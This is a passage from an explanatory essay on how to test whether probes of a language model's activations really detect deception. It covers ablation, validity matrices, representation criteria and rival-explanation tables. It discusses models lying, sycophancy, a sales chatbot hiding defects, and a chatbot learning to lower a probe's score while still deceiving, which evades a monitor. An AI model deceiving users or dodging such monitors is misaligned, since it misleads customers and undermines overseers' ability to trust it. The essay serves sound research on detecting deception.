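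Ablation has an additional difficulty, because a model may hold the same information in several places or have backup mechanisms that take over when the main one is missing. When Jayabahu removed the direction for the secret bit from the reward-trained Gemma model, the model still answered allies truthfully. But a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. The ablation had not removed the bit, so the truthful answers do not show that the model did not use it.

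Removing more directions did not eliminate the signal either. After Jayabahu removed four directions at layer 32, a new probe still scored 0.591, slightly above the 0.576 that shuffled labels could produce. After eight, the score was 0.608. Replacing the entire activation with one from another trial flipped the model's answers, so the model was using some part of the activation, but this test does not show which part.

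Before concluding that a signal has no effect on lying, researchers should train a new probe after the ablation to check that the signal is gone. For steering, they should show that adding some vector at the same layer and token can change the model's answers without making them incoherent.

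## How the tests combine

Each test of a candidate signal rules out some explanations and leaves others open, so researchers have to judge several results together. Psychologists faced this problem long before brain-imaging studies of lying, because a questionnaire meant to measure one trait might measure another.

### Several traits, several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every score as a combination of a trait and the method used to measure it. When pupils rate a classmate's honesty, the result depends on both the classmate and how the pupils use the scale. A probe's score likewise depends on both what the model is doing and the prompts and labels in the probe's training data.

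To separate the two influences, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the scores. The resulting grid is the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It should meet four requirements:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly.
2. They correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
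4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researchers use.

The first requirement concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity.

Suppose a language model advises customers in 200 scenarios and can sometimes earn a commission. Researchers train one probe to detect when the model deceives the customer and another to detect when it selfishly puts the commission first. Human judges who know the facts also rate every conversation for deception and selfishness. The table gives invented correlations for two possible outcomes.

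| Pair of scores | What they share | Specific deception probe | Confounded deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by probe, deception by judges | Trait | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Selfishness by probe, selfishness by judges | Trait | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Deception by probe, selfishness by judges | Neither | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Selfishness by probe, deception by judges | Neither | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Deception by probe, selfishness by probe | Method | 0.45 | 0.80 |
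| Deception by judges, selfishness by judges | Method | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The confounded probe fails the second and third requirements because it correlates less with judged deception (0.50) than with judged selfishness (0.55) or the selfishness probe (0.80). Its correlation with judged deception would look like a success on its own and would not reveal this failure. The specific probe passes both requirements. The fourth requirement means little with only two traits, because each method gives just one correlation between traits.

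Measures of honesty failed this kind of test in one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, which uses data from 1934. Schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' honesty correlated only 0.12 with honesty scores on a word-association test. The same ratings correlated slightly more with that test's scores for courtesy (0.14) and school drive (0.15), and far more with the children's ratings of courtesy (0.74) and school drive (0.78). The ratings may have reflected the children's general opinion of each classmate.

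Noise also lowers correlations, which Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, count among the weaknesses of the original method. The honesty ratings had a reliability of 0.80, meaning roughly how well a measure agrees with a repeat of itself, but the word-association scores for honesty had only 0.38. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

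0.12 / √(0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 0.22

The same correction gives 0.30 for courtesy and 0.28 for school drive, so noise does not explain the failure. Marsh and colleagues recommend measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, correcting for error, and testing each requirement statistically.

Lee and colleagues cite Campbell and Fiske for the idea behind their control game, but they did not train a separate neural predictor of selfishness. They therefore have only part of Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

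### When does a signal represent deception?

Philosophers have asked more generally when an internal state represents something. A state can carry information about a thing without representing it. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone whose prism glasses make them reach to the left for an object on the right. Their brain activity carries as much information about the object as it would without the glasses, so the amount of information does not reveal the mistake. The amount of information also does not determine which of several correlated things the activity represents.

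Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria and a test for each.

The information test requires a probe to predict the property on new examples. For deception, this is the ordinary detection test, which a confounded signal can pass.

The system has to use the information to perform its task. To test this, researchers change the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain but probes for other properties barely change. The system's output should then get worse in the expected way. For instance, if the change removes information about whether a subject is singular, the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" should move closer together. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change has affected something else.

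In a bluffing game, removing a deception signal should make the model lose more often because it reveals what it would have hidden. A model that wrote nonsense would also lose more often, but not for that reason. Harding's second criterion is a demanding test of specificity because the researchers would also have to show that probes for selfishness, role-play and obedience still gave the same readings. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding suggests checking those that are part of a plausible explanation of the behaviour, and comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

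To pass the misrepresentation test, it must be possible for the state to be wrong, and correcting it should improve the output. This test is harder to apply to deception because the signal may be a plan to deceive, which does not describe anything and so cannot be wrong in this way. If the signal is instead the model's record of having deceived someone, it could be wrong, and the model might then confess to a lie it never told.

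Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for beliefs rather than for deception:

- *Accuracy* requires the signal to match the truth on questions where the model should have true beliefs. The equivalent for deception is agreement with the labels on clear cases.
- *Coherence* requires consistent readings for rewordings and for logically related statements.
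- *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the signal to work across subjects. A deception signal would have to work on omission and sycophancy as well as on fabrication.
- *Use* requires the signal to guide what the model writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone is not enough, because in any usable dataset other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth. In earlier work, they found that the accuracy of some truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements.

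A deception signal should also differ from a belief signal in coherence. Negating a statement reverses its truth, so a belief signal should reverse too. But a deception signal should be high whether Mary misleads John with the true remark that Valentino has been ill or lies to him by saying "Valentino has not been ill."

The criteria differ on whether to include misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant, because anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure.

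They also differ in scope. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so a signal the model used only for sycophantic lies could meet them on that task. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account should not depend on the task. The same signal would do badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, but they treat that requirement as practical and accept that better methods might find a common pattern where simple probes do not.

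### Tests that share data or labels

Two successes are stronger evidence than one only if a confounded signal could have passed the first test and failed the second. Suppose that a deception-specific signal passes each of two tests 80% of the time, while a role-play signal passes each 20% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of the specific signal by 4. Starting from even odds, one success raises the probability that the signal is specific to deception to 80%, and two successes on unrelated tests raise it to 94%. If any signal that passes one test also passes the other, the probability stays at 80% after the second success.

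Campbell and Fiske describe independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between very different methods is evidence that a measure is valid, whereas agreement between nearly identical ones shows only that it is reliable. Most real tests lie between these extremes.

Using the same people's labels to train and test a probe is a particular problem. If the judges in the commission example had also supplied the probes' training labels, the correlation of 0.60 might show only that the deception probe had learned the judges' habits. If the judges mistook role-play for deception, the probe would learn the same mistake, and comparing its scores with their judgments would not reveal it. This is one reason Smith and colleagues regard the lack of trustworthy examples as the main obstacle to progress on deception detection.

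The persona results of von Klinski and colleagues come from three models, which are not independent replications because all three answered the same questions and one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, checked all the answers. In every test, the factually correct answer is counted as the honest one.

All the results in the brain study come from the same 33 people. The same control game supplied both the correction and the selfish honest choices in the hard test, so an oddity of that game could affect both.

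### Which tests exclude which rivals

The next table compares ten rival explanations with seven tests. "Yes" means a signal that tracks only the rival should fail the test. A dash means it could pass, unless the researchers controlled for the rival in some other way.

| Rival | Random labels and directions | Selfish but honest choices | Hard or stressful honest answers | Obedience and likelihood varied | Same falsehood in requested fiction | True but misleading statements | Signal removed |
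|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, or a dataset that is easy to separate | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Selfish motive | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Effort or arousal | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Obedience or disobedience | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Unlikely answers | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Role-play | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Wording | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
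| Knowledge of the true answer | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Stating what one disbelieves, without misleading anyone | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| By-product with no effect on lying | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

In the fourth test, the true answer is sometimes the obedient and likely one and sometimes the disobedient and unlikely one. Both kinds of case are needed, because if every true answer disobeyed an instruction, a signal that tracked obedience rather than deception would pass.

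No test excludes more than four of the ten rival explanations. Removing the signal is needed to show that it affects lying, but the last column has only two entries because removing a selfish motive would also reduce lying.

Five of the tests would cover every row without the random baselines or the misleading statements, but both are still worth running. Random baselines take much less work than removing a signal, and misleading statements show whether the signal also responds to deception that involves no lies.

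The table can only include rivals that somebody has thought of. For example, the "Did you lie?" probe passed every confound test on Gemma 4 but failed under a shared persona prompt.

### Two candidates

The corrected predictor of Lee and colleagues and the probe of von Klinski and colleagues are two of the better-tested candidates. In the table below, "excluded" means the candidate succeeded where a signal that tracked only the rival should have failed. "Still standing" means a relevant comparison or the candidate's own design leaves the rival possible, and "untested" means nobody has made the comparison.

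| Rival | Corrected predictor, Lee and colleagues | Probe, von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, or a dataset that is easy to separate | Excluded, but needs repeating | Excluded |
| Selfish motive | Excluded | Excluded |
| Effort or arousal | Still standing | Untested |
| Obedience or disobedience | Excluded | Excluded |
| Unlikely answers | Excluded | Excluded |
| Role-play | Excluded | Excluded |
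| Wording | Excluded | Excluded |
| Knowledge of the true answer | Excluded | Excluded |
| Stating what one disbelieves, without misleading anyone | Untested | Still standing |
| By-product with no effect on lying | Untested | Untested |

The brain study's design rules out several rival explanations without a separate test. Participants chose whether to lie, played for real money, and saw the amounts whether they lied or not. They also lied in about half of the rounds, so lying was not unusual.

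Effort remains a possible explanation because the control game can remove only the effort that both games require. Lee and colleagues add that managing other people's impressions may matter more when a message can be false. Their study also lacks false messages that don't mislead anyone. Letting the receiver see the amounts could add some.

The evidence against obedience as an explanation is stronger for the probe. Its AUROC on Llama was 0.978 when both answers came after the assistant prompt, which favours the true answer, and 0.976 when both came after the persona prompt, which favours the false one. If the probe tracked obedience or likelihood, its ranking of the true and false answers should have reversed between the two prompts.

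Neither role-play nor selfishness can explain the probe's success on simple sums, because the model plays no character and neither answer benefits it. But either could still affect the probe's scores on other tasks. For example, the probe might score a selfish but honest answer as dishonest, and von Klinski and colleagues did not test such answers.

The probe cannot count as deception-specific, however, because von Klinski and colleagues designed it to flag falsehoods even in role-play that the user requested.

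Neither team tested whether changing its signal affects lying. The two signals may have nothing in common, so a test of one cannot substitute for a missing test of the other.

### How much evidence is enough?

Some researchers would accept a detector even if tests had left many alternative explanations open. Smith and colleagues, who are among the most demanding critics, accept that a detector "with any signal at all" could help reduce risks, for example by drawing attention to suspicious reasoning during safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues' argument for targeted probes also supports choosing a detector for a particular threat.

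A company that worries about its sales chatbot hiding product defects needs to know, in practice, how many such cases a probe catches and how many false alarms it raises. The company can measure both on realistic conversations without settling what the probe detects. The probe may still be useful if it detects eagerness to close a sale, just as a pregnancy test is useful although it measures a hormone.

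This works only while the confound and the deception occur together. A new model or a different sales script could separate them, so the company would have to retest the probe after either change. Training the chatbot to keep the probe's score low could also separate them, since the chatbot might learn to sound less eager while still hiding defects.

Smith and colleagues give another reason to want more than a limited detector. Developers can often measure an easily defined and observed fault, such as sycophancy, from a model's behaviour and train it away without a detector. A model that deceived strategically might try to defeat those methods. A detector would be most valuable against such a model, but researchers have the fewest trustworthy examples of strategic deception to test one on. Defenders of limited detectors can reply that an imperfect warning is still better than none, provided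 that nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof of honesty.

The evidence needed also depends on what people want to conclude. To support an accusation, the signal must appear only during deception, so any alternative explanation the tests haven't ruled out is a possible reason why an honest speaker triggered it. Lee and colleagues add that forensic use would have to account for differences between individuals. If people want to treat the signal's absence as general assurance of honesty, it must respond to every kind of deception that matters. A signal specific to fabrication could support an accusation but miss a model that misleads by omission.

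Researchers need both kinds of evidence to support a scientific claim that a signal is specific to deception, along with evidence about what the signal does inside the brain or model. Harding doesn't set an exact threshold because experiments can only approximate the ideal tests, and how closely they must do so depends on what researchers want to explain.
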